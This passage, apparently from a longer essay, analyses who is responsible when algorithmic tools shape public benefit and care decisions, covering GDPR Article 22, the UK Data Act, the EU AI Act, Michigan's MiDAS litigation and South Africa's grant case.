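Martin Dray was hiding his own choice when he told Joan Pell that the computer had refused her. Kerr could say the same to Hale much more fairly, because assessors cannot change the tool's result. The manual suggests similar wording for assessors, that "the system has generated an outcome" from a set of rules. Assessors would be more candid if they added that the government wrote those rules.

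The delegate who signs is in a similar position. A delegate who signed without reading the answers would be culpably careless, since checking them is part of the job. But the delegate can't be culpable for a class that the law dictated, and refusing to sign would probably leave Hale with no funding.

Kerr might be tempted to record that Hale needs help with every shower, so that the tool gives him what she thinks he needs. Her motive would be better than the Boston clerks', and in an urgent case many people would forgive her. But an applicant with the same needs whose assessor answered honestly would get less. The false answer would also hide the tool's mistake from anyone checking it, because the records would show a frail man receiving a suitable budget.

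When asked about results that clients called cruel, the department replied that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" and that assessors play a critical role. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* took this to mean that errors were the assessors' fault. The department didn't go that far, but its legal position implies it, because if the Rules define the right class as whatever the algorithm calculates, the algorithm can't be wrong and any error must lie in the answers. The pilots of Flight 447 were treated the same way under the American certification standard. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that an assessor's input might be right and the output "entirely wrong", which is true if the right class is the one that matches the care a person needs.

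Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that Australian governments have handed difficult decisions to computers, making it hard to say who decided. This is fair about individual cases but too generous to the government about the rule against overrides, because Pugh told senators that the decision to remove the override was "made by government". Ministers chose the rule knowing that officials would have to follow it, and they can change it.

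### Whether an override would move the blame

An override would make Kerr responsible for more. If she could raise Hale's class and didn't, a low budget would be partly her decision, and his family could reasonably ask her why. The added responsibility seems fair in return for the power to help him, provided she has time to use that power and knows enough about the algorithm to recognise a mistake.

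It would be unfair to hold Kerr responsible for a recurring fault in the tool. Suppose it underrates everyone whose symptoms vary through the day. Kerr may meet three such people in a year and think each one unusual, while the department has the records of everyone like them. If the department could answer every complaint by saying that the assessor could have overridden the result, it would have less reason to fix the rule, and its assessors would be in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the tool's errors.

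The Senate's bill would also give assessors more reason to raise a result than to leave it alone. As Aged Care Insite describes the bill, they could correct a result that was too low but not one that was too high. An assessor who leaves a low class in place may later have to explain that decision to an injured person's family. If she raises it without good reason, the cost falls on people further down the queue, who won't know she made the decision. Suppose assessors rightly raise 40 people's budgets by 10,000 dollars each and needlessly raise another 100 by the same amount. The needless increases cost 1 million dollars, which would have paid for 50 people at 20,000 dollars each.

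Pressure from the department could instead discourage overrides. The department already monitors them through its contracts with assessment organisations. In Allegheny County, hotline staff sometimes agreed with their tool against their own judgement because a team was counting their overrides. An assessor whose employer wants its contract renewed might leave Hale's class unchanged for the same reason.

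It also matters who holds the power. The bill would give it to assessors, who have met the applicant. The Ombudsman would give it to delegates, who are already the legal decision-makers but may know Hale only from his file, as Dray knew Pell. The government's planned route leaves the decision with the department, which can most fairly be blamed for an error because it can also see whether the same fault affects other people. But this route will help Hale only if the delegate refers his case and the department agrees that it is exceptional, which it is not if the tool is wrong about everyone with variable symptoms.

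## Legal tests of whether the official or the algorithm decided

Australia's aged-care delegates are the legal decision-makers even though they are allowed to approve only the class the tool produces. Under European data protection law, an official's signature doesn't settle whether the official or the software decided, and the citizen's rights depend on which did. Joan Pell can normally insist that a person look at her claim if software alone refused her housing supplement, but not if Martin Dray refused it, because a person has then in theory already looked.

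An agency could therefore reduce its obligations to Pell by having an officer sign the letter. How easily it could do this depends on how much Dray must contribute before the decision counts as his.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a legal entitlement to 300 a month is clearly such an effect.

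In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition, so an agency can break the law even if Pell never complains. The court also said that an organisation may fully automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A benefits agency would normally need the legal authorisation. Consent would be a poor basis, since a tenant who needs the money can hardly say no.

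The authorising law must contain safeguards that at least let Pell give her side, challenge the decision and get a person to intervene. It must also require the agency to use appropriate statistical methods and correct inaccurate data. Under Article 15, she could ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An honest answer would include the three-month average, the fact she most needs for an appeal.

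Breaking these rules can lead to large fines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an 825 million euro fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

The European Commission proposed replacing the prohibition in Article 22 with a more permissive rule, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the national governments negotiating the text appeared to have dropped that change by March 2026. In October, Rijo was still describing Article 22 as a restriction on automated decisions.

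### When a score counts as the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the commissioner to court.

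The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's scoring met the second condition because it was automated. On the third, the judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. They also held that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a probability. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

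The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ might not get an explanation of the score from either.

The least obvious part of the ruling was whether a score is a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave to answer this. A score that lenders often disregarded might not count as a decision.

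To apply this to Pell, a court would have to find out how much the agency's officers rely on the score. Refusing 970 of every 1,000 claims that score 70 or more would resemble the banks' behaviour, whereas refusing 600 would suggest that the officers make up their own minds. But agreement rates are as ambiguous as override rates, so the court should also ask what Dray and his colleagues do when the score is wrong.

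Pell's case also differs from OQ's because a single agency runs the tool and employs the officer. The agency can't claim that an outside lender made the decision, so the gap that worried the judges is narrower. But the agency could still avoid Article 22 by calling every score preparatory and having Dray sign the result. The court's concern about evasion applies equally to that arrangement, though the judgment doesn't settle the point.

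### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The old article prohibited fully automated decisions with significant effects, subject to exceptions, while the new ones generally allow them if the organisation has safeguards. Stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about a person's health or ethnicity.

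Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Pell could use these safeguards to explain how schools pay their cooks. But Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that they do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it.

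Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was the product of profiling, which means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as their economic situation. A score for how likely Pell's claim is to fail looks like profiling, so it should count against the agency, though the Act doesn't specify how heavily.

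Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could help if they required a reviewer to open the original documents. But a minister who wanted cheaper decisions could propose that any trained officer's signature is enough, and the government runs many of the agencies that would benefit.

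Under a different rule, the intelligence services' decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Dray had such an opportunity and didn't use it. Parliament worded the two rules differently in the same section of the Act, so "meaningful" involvement presumably requires more than an unused chance to intervene.

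The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Under the draft's practical conditions for meaningful human involvement, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, a reviewer should have suitable training and the power to change the result, and should review every case and the relevant data before the decision takes effect. The final version was still "forthcoming" in mid-November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

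On these conditions, Dray's involvement was probably not meaningful. He signed before the letter went out and had the authority to grant the claim, but he didn't read the payslips, and nobody had told him about the three-month window. Pell should therefore keep her safeguards despite his signature.

### Whether a reviewer can remove the safeguards

An agency can't escape Article 22C just by adding an official's signature, but it may believe that it has. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the ICO looked at automated recruitment and found that many employers described their tools as support for human decisions, though there was often no meaningful human involvement. ICO (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, also mentions evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently.

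The American privacy group EPIC told the ICO that its guidance left "a massive loophole", because a person could press a button while the software made all the meaningful decisions. This seems mistaken on the wording of the Act, since someone who only presses a button is not meaningfully involved. But EPIC may be right about what will happen in practice. Pell's refusal letter carries Dray's name and doesn't mention the ten-minute limit or which page he read. If the agency wrongly classes the refusal as a human decision, it won't send her the information that might have led her to challenge that classification.

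Adding a genuine reviewer lawfully removes the safeguards. This is a reasonable exchange if the reviewer is good, because a person considers Pell's case before the refusal, without Pell having to ask for it afterwards. But a conscientious officer could read every payslip and still misunderstand how schools pay their cooks. Pell would then have no right under Article 22C to correct the officer and would have to rely on an ordinary appeal.

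The test also applies to each decision separately, but an agency organises its work by office. Suppose Dray looks properly at 5 of his 45 files on a given day. The other 40 claimants are owed the safeguards and those 5 are not, but nobody records which are which. The agency's safest course is to offer the safeguards to everyone whose claim the tool has scored. It would then also have no reason to exaggerate what Dray does.

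The rules for police and prosecutors let them omit the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A review like this could have helped Pell if the reviewer had opened her file, but not if he had read only the same summary page.

A finding that Dray was not meaningfully involved would not settle whether he was to blame. It would help to excuse him if the caseload made a proper review impossible, but would come close to blaming him if he had time to read the payslips and chose not to. Article 22C doesn't require a court to choose between these explanations, because Pell needs the safeguards in either case.

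### The Tameside duty of inquiry

Claimants in England can also challenge a decision without first showing whether a person or a machine made it. They can argue that the public authority breached its Tameside duty, named after a 1976 case, to take reasonable steps to find out what it needed to know before deciding.

Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, which take pupils of all abilities. After a local election, the new councillors decided to keep the grammar schools, so they had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, judged its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

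The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the minister. Huq explains that Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

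Dray does badly on both of Lord Diplock's questions. The statute required him to ask whether Pell's regular income was below 1,400, but he asked, in effect, whether the screen recommended refusal. As for reasonable steps, the information he needed was already in the file and would have taken four minutes to read.

Later cases make the duty to inquire less demanding than this suggests. In 2014, in a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. A judge may not intervene just because further inquiries would have been sensible. The authority breaks the law only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, a test called the *Wednesbury* standard. In 2019 the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the more discretion an authority has, the more important it is that the authority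 has the relevant information.

Huq argues that when an authority relies substantially on a tool's recommendation, it may need to inquire into the tool as well as the facts of the case. The authority should know whether the tool suits the decision and how reliable it is. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the tool. Extending the inquiry to the tool is sensible, because an official who knows nothing about its reliability can't judge how much weight to give its score as evidence.

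The agency in Pell's case had some evidence that the tool was reliable, since it had matched past decisions in 94 per cent of cases. But that figure was almost no evidence of how the tool handled claims from people like her. Suppose the test used 1,000 old claims, including 10 from school cooks, and the tool got all 10 wrong. If the supplier had corrected all 10 errors, the match rate would have risen only from 94 to 95 per cent. To learn how the tool handled lump sums, the agency would have had to test those claims separately.

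Whether the law required that extra test depends partly on how strictly judges review the agency's inquiries. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of English administrative law, argues in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law* that the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He doubts the *Wednesbury* standard is enough and suggests judges might review more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate because, if an authority relies heavily on a tool, information about the tool's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. Judges can therefore expect more inquiry without adopting a new standard.

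The two approaches would probably give the same result for an agency that had never tested its tool, but might give different results in Pell's case. Under the existing standard, the agency could argue that a reasonable authority might be satisfied with 94 per cent, and that a separate test on lump sums would have been sensible but not required. Pell could answer that the statute uses the words "regular income", so how a tool handles irregular pay is central to the decision. That is a good answer, but a judge applying the existing standard might not accept it. Craig's approach would give her a better chance, and the case for it is stronger when a tool decides thousands of claims, because one missing test then leads to the same error in every claim it affects.

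The duty falls on the authority, so Pell wouldn't have to show whether Dray, the purchasing team or the engineer should have known more. For the same reason, a ruling in her favour would not identify who was at fault.

### Human overseers under the EU AI Act

The tests above apply after a decision has been made, while the EU's AI Act sets out in advance what an official who oversees a tool must be able to do. The Act bans some uses of AI and allows "high-risk" systems, which include some that affect access to essential services, only if they meet detailed requirements. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system (in Pell's case, the supplier), and the deployer, who uses it (the agency).

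The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse a result, and to stop the system. An arrangement like Australia's, in which assessors may never replace the class the tool assigns, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements if the tool counted as a high-risk AI system. Article 14 leaves some room for argument, because it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

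The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The agency must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. They must also tell people when such a system helps to make a decision about them.

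Dray's agency gave him authority but little else. He could not understand the tool's limits or interpret a score of 83 correctly, because neither the supplier nor the agency had told him about the three-month window. Article 26 doesn't mention time, so it is less clear whether ten minutes a file counts as "necessary support". The ten-minute limit should count against the agency if training and authority are useless without enough time to use them.

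*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the way the Act divides these duties. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where managers set the workload. A provider could put a warning on Dray's screen while his manager kept giving him 45 files a day. Awareness is also hard to enforce. To show that an overseer relied on a tool too much, an investigator usually has to know the right answer, and for many decisions nobody knows it. Pell's case is unusually easy because her payslips show the right answer.

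Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. That would be better than just warning people about automation bias, provided the standards covered workload. Experiments on the bias give little reason to think that a warning is enough.

The agency doesn't have to comply with either article yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing the technical standards and setting up national authorities. Its full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the new date at 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes benefit tools. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish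 law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that this date covers access to essential services.

Agencies with older tools may have even longer. A high-risk system already in use before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that bought its tool in 2025 and made no significant design changes could wait until that 2030 deadline.

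Organisations already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but the 2026 amendments weakened it by adding that organisations need not guarantee any particular level. The postponement doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so for the next year that article will protect a claimant in the EU more than the AI Act's rules on oversight do.

### The tests applied to Joan Pell's refusal

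Pell's country is invented, so each law can apply there in turn. The table compares the refusal Dray signed with two variations. In one, he reads the payslips, forms his own view and still refuses. In the other, the software sends the refusal without him.

| Test | Dray reads only the summary | Dray reads the payslips | No officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 22 | Probably applies if officers nearly always follow the score | May still apply for the same reason | Applies |
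| UK Article 22C | Probably applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Tameside duty | Agency probably in breach | Agency probably not in breach | Agency probably in breach |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, once in force | Agency in breach if it left him untrained | Same | Agency in breach unless someone else oversees the tool |

The EU and UK rules could give different answers if Dray considered Pell's file carefully but his colleagues do not usually take such care. In SCHUFA, the court considered how lenders usually treat a score, so Article 22 might still cover Pell's score. The UK test concerns human involvement in the particular decision, so Article 22C would not cover Pell's refusal. The EU approach is easier for a claimant to use, because a court can measure an office's habits more reliably than it can reconstruct what one officer did in ten minutes.

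The AI Act could also weaken Pell's position under Article 22, because once the agency has trained Dray and given him the power to override, it can cite both as evidence that he makes the decisions. But Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to question a result, and an overseer with that ability may still sign whatever recommendation appears on the screen. If Dray's office kept refusing 97 per cent of claims above the threshold, a court should ask how he had used his training before accepting that the decision was his.

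Winning on any of these tests would not automatically get Pell her money. The data protection rules could give her an explanation and a person to hear her side. After a successful Tameside challenge, the agency would normally have to decide the claim again with the right information. An ordinary appeal would probably be quicker, because a tribunal that could reconsider the facts would only have to read the payslips and apply the words "regular income", without deciding who had refused her.

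## Liability for the signing official, the agency and the supplier

If Joan Pell wins an appeal after five months, the agency will owe her the 1,500 it should have paid. By then she may have borrowed money for her rent, and a tribunal that only corrects benefit decisions usually can't make anyone pay the interest. To recover it, she has to show that somebody is liable. She could try Martin Dray, his agency or the company that supplied the tool, but countries differ a great deal in which of them she can sue.

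### State liability in Germany

Under section 839 of the German Civil Code, an official who intentionally or negligently breaches a duty he owes to a citizen must compensate the citizen for the damage. Article 34 of the constitution moves that liability to the public body he works for. Pell would therefore sue the agency. The agency could recover the money from Dray only if he had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which roughly means ignoring something that anyone in his position would have noticed.

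Dray was careless not to read the June payslip, but he had only ten minutes for each file, so this was probably not gross negligence. A court might disagree if the agency had warned him about lump sums and he had deleted the warning. The rule lets Dray decide doubtful claims without worrying that he will lose his savings over an ordinary mistake.

The state pays only if some official was at fault, although Pell wouldn't have to identify which one. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that the state could not escape liability for a land registry's excessive delays in processing applications by pointing to the office's workload. If Pell carelessly failed to appeal, she would lose compensation for any damage the appeal would have prevented.

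Fault is harder to find when a machine fails and nobody was careless. In 1986 the same court considered a case about a traffic light in North Rhine-Westphalia that had shown green in two conflicting directions. It accepted that the authority could be liable under a regional law that covers unlawful measures regardless of fault. Without a law like that, Pell would get no damages if the agency had tested its tool properly and no reasonable test would have found the error.

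### How discretion protects the American government

In the United States, since the Westfall Act of 1988, a person harmed by a federal employee's carelessness at work has had to sue the government rather than the employee. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows such claims, but with an exception for "discretionary functions". The government is not liable for an official's use of this kind of discretion, even if the official abused it.

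The Supreme Court explained the exception in the case of Kevan Berkovitz, who caught polio from an oral vaccine when he was two months old. His family alleged that regulators had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the law required. In 1988 the court let the claim proceed, because officials have no discretion to skip a mandatory step. If the rules leave a choice, judges ask whether it is the kind that involves policy, such as weighing safety against cost. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the court gave the example of an official who drives badly on duty. The exception doesn't cover this, because the constant judgement that driving takes isn't about policy.

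If this law covered Pell's agency, a regulation requiring officers to read every payslip would remove the protection, because Dray would have had no right to ignore it. Without such a regulation, the claimant could still argue that skimming a file is more like bad driving than making policy. But setting the caseload at 45 files a day involves balancing speed against accuracy, so a court would probably treat it as policy. It would probably treat the agency's decision to buy the tool and accept its three-month average the same way. The government is therefore least likely to have to pay damages for the choices that did most to cause the error.

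Lipsky thought that discretion made officials hard to supervise, and here it also makes their employer hard to sue. A decent reason for this is that judges shouldn't set an agency's staffing levels through damages claims. That reason is weaker when nobody considered policy. The engineer chose three months because the data arrived quickly, and the purchasing team never asked about it. This makes no difference under *Gaubert*, because the test is whether a decision lends itself to policy analysis, even if no one did the analysis.

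Citizens can sometimes sue officials personally for violating the Constitution. Qualified immunity protects the official unless earlier law had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. A statute, Section 1983, authorises these suits against state and local officials, and against private parties who act with them. No equivalent statute covers federal officials. Judges used to allow some suits against them anyway, but according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022), the Supreme Court has almost ended that practice.

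Section 1983 does not allow damages against a state itself. When Michigan's computer system produced false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of people, some of them sued the agency in state court and others sued the agency's employees and contractors in federal court.

### Michigan's MiDAS and the claim against the agency

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $52 million and began handling unemployment claims in October 2013. It used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions, to decide whether a person had obtained benefits by fraud. If the person didn't return a questionnaire or ticked certain answers, the system recorded fraud. It could also spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, the method that produced false debts under Robodebt. The agency then demanded the money back with penalties and interest and took it from wages and tax refunds.

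The state's auditor reviewed 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93 per cent did not involve fraud, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. The agency says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

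Grant Bauserman had collected benefits for about six months after leaving his job. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had deliberately misled it and owed 19,910 dollars. He protested on time through its website. Six months later, with his protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. In September 2015 it reviewed what he had sent, found that he had been entitled to every payment, and gave the money back.

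His lawsuit mattered because, after that refund, he could gain nothing more from an ordinary benefits appeal. He had still gone without his money because of an accusation that no official had checked. He and others claimed damages for the loss of property without due process, meaning proper notice and a chance to be heard.

The agency argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late and should have used the appeals in the unemployment statute. The dispute over timing lasted until 2019, when the state's highest court ruled that the six-month filing period began when the agency took their property. Bauserman and a second plaintiff, Teddy Broe, had filed in time, but a third, Karl Williams, had not and lost his claim.

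In July 2022, by four votes to three, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution. They can't do so if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy, but neither exception applied in this case. The state is also liable for its agents' actions whether or not they were following a policy, so a claimant doesn't have to show that somebody senior approved the error. In a separate opinion, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, the court ruled out governmental immunity as a defence to such claims.

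Two of the dissenting judges objected that only a legislature may create a right to damages. The objection is serious because damages are paid from money the legislature controls. But the legislature could have avoided the ruling by providing an adequate remedy, and it can still provide one.

The state agreed to pay 20 million dollars in October 2022. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people were to share the money, an average of 6,250 dollars each before lawyers' fees. Their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost. The settlement covered only people whom the agency had made to pay, or whose tax refunds it had taken, without a hearing, so the accused people it left out were not all uncompensated victims. But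 some, like Williams, were left out for reasons unrelated to what they had suffered.

### The claims against Michigan's officials and contractors

In 2017 Patti Cahoo and other claimants sued nineteen agency employees and three companies in federal court. Two years later the Sixth Circuit denied the employees immunity on the due-process claim. It reasoned that any reasonable official would have known it was unlawful to cut off people's benefits without notice or a hearing, as the claimants alleged the agency had done, even if a computer did it.

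The claimants then had the much harder task of showing what each defendant had done. In 2021, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan considered the claims against the remaining defendants in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Debra Singleton had run the collections unit, but she had no say in deciding whether anyone had committed fraud and no power to stop a collection. The judge dismissed the claims against her and two other managers.

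The judge kept two people in the case. Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director in April 2014, six months after the launch. She had the final say over the system's forms and any changes to it, and her name appeared on the fraud notices under the words "authorized by". Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, helped approve the forms. He testified that he had advised against using the logic trees to find fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice, though it is unclear whether he told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. Moffett-Massey switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

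Two companies also stayed in the case, for reasons directly relevant to Pell's supplier. CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and helped write its specification, which called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It had recommended spreading a person's earnings when better information was missing, and had also recommended a clearer questionnaire, but the agency ignored that second recommendation. FAST Enterprises had built the system. Both companies argued that the agency had made the decisions and was the real cause of the harm.

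The judge replied that an adviser can be a legal cause of a decision if it was foreseeable that the decision-maker would follow the advice. He relied on a case in which a probation department had recommended a treatment programme with religious content and another judge had adopted the recommendation. The department was still liable, because judges naturally follow neutral advisers without investigating for themselves. A supplier whose tool displays the word "refuse" to an officer who has ten minutes per file is in much the same position, and on this reasoning Dray's signature would not protect the supplier.

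FAST also said that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The judge rejected this defence because Michigan law already required the agency's designated representatives to examine claims, and MiDAS was plainly not one of them. FAST had also promised in its contract that the forms would meet legal requirements. These rulings meant only that a jury could have found the companies liable.

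In June 2023, two of the three Sixth Circuit judges in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey, and no jury ever heard the case. Only four claimants were left by then. All had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, and it took their money months or years later, after sending notices and allowing 30 days to appeal. The majority called the system "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but granted immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that notices like these were inadequate.

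An official answers under Section 1983 only for her own conduct. The majority wrote that complaints about unanswered telephones and returned mail might shame the agency, but that nothing in the evidence connected them to these two defendants. That is fair to each defendant separately. It also shows how the problem of many hands can defeat a claim, because even though somebody was responsible for every fault, the claimants had to show who was responsible for each one. The dissenting judge, Alice Batchelder, thought that the harm began with the fraud finding and that a jury should decide what the director and her adviser had done.

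The contractors settled, and the claimants dropped the suit in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). No court held any of the nineteen employees liable or decided whether the companies were liable.

### South Africa's social-grant case

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults who have almost no income. Software checks their bank accounts and government databases. Under rules introduced in April 2022, the bank check overrode the databases when the two conflicted, and people could not submit new evidence on appeal. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April. The government had also cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand, so the checks alone can't explain the fall.

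Pell would recognise the problem with the checks. They could count a deposit as income even if it was a loan or money received on someone else's behalf, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), two campaigning organisations asked the Gauteng High Court to rule that "income" means money a person receives regularly.

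In January 2025 the court ruled against the state. It found the bank and database checks unlawful, according to IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement by one of the applicants that won the case. The judge also ordered the government to accept applications in person, stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and raise the grant and the income limit over time.

The organisations had asked for declarations, corrected rules and plans, not damages. Such remedies can help millions of people who would never hire a lawyer, whereas the Michigan settlement reached about 3,200. But a better rule in 2025 does not compensate someone the software wrongly excluded in 2023.

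The ruling has not yet taken effect, because the Gauteng High Court allowed the state to appeal and an appeal normally suspends the order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The state's lawyers accepted that out-of-date databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal, and that having humans decide instead would cause "administrative paralysis". The lawyers put the cost of the High Court's orders at up to 139 billion rand a year, as Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa*. That figure depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it isn't an estimate of what accurate checks would cost.

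The applicants said that a third of database results were wrong and that 99 per cent of appeals failed, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. It is more likely that appeals failed because people could not add the evidence that would have shown the mistake than because nearly all the appeals were hopeless. The state had conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow. The appeal judges had not given judgment by 25 November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

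### The supplier under European product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for companies that sell software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely.

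Pell would gain little from any of this, because the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data in professional use. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. Losing 300 a month is pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that doesn't result from injury or damage to property.

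If the refusal caused Pell depression and a doctor diagnosed it, her harm would be of a kind the directive covers. Dray's failure to read the payslips would not reduce what the supplier owed her, because a manufacturer remains fully liable when someone else also contributed to the harm. But she would have to show that the tool was defective, which under the directive means that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The supplier would reply that a wrong income figure is not a safety problem. That argument would be much weaker for software that sets a patient's dose or sends out ambulances.

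Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the agency would need a term in its contract with the supplier to recover its own losses. A tool on the market before the deadline stays under the 1985 directive, and lawyers long disagreed about whether that directive covered software.

A second law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people who claimed that someone's fault had led an AI system to harm them. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. Which harms counted would have depended on national law, so economic loss could have qualified in some countries. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and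 it did so later that year. Pell's claim against the supplier therefore depends on ordinary national law, which in Germany, for example, rarely compensates economic loss caused by a stranger's carelessness.

### Correcting errors and preventing them

Who should pay depends partly on who could have prevented the harm. Suppose a tool gives the wrong result in 500 of 10,000 cases and officials correct 20 per cent of these errors, leaving 400. If officials corrected twice as many, 300 would remain. If the supplier instead halved the tool's errors to 250 and officials still corrected 20 per cent, 200 would remain.

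If a tool makes *E* errors and officials correct a share *c* of them, *E*(1 − *c*) remain. Halving the tool's errors would halve the number that remain, while doubling the share corrected would remove another *Ec*. Halving the tool's errors is therefore better when officials catch fewer than a third of them. If officials already catch 40 per cent, raising that to 80 per cent would do more good, provided they could manage it.

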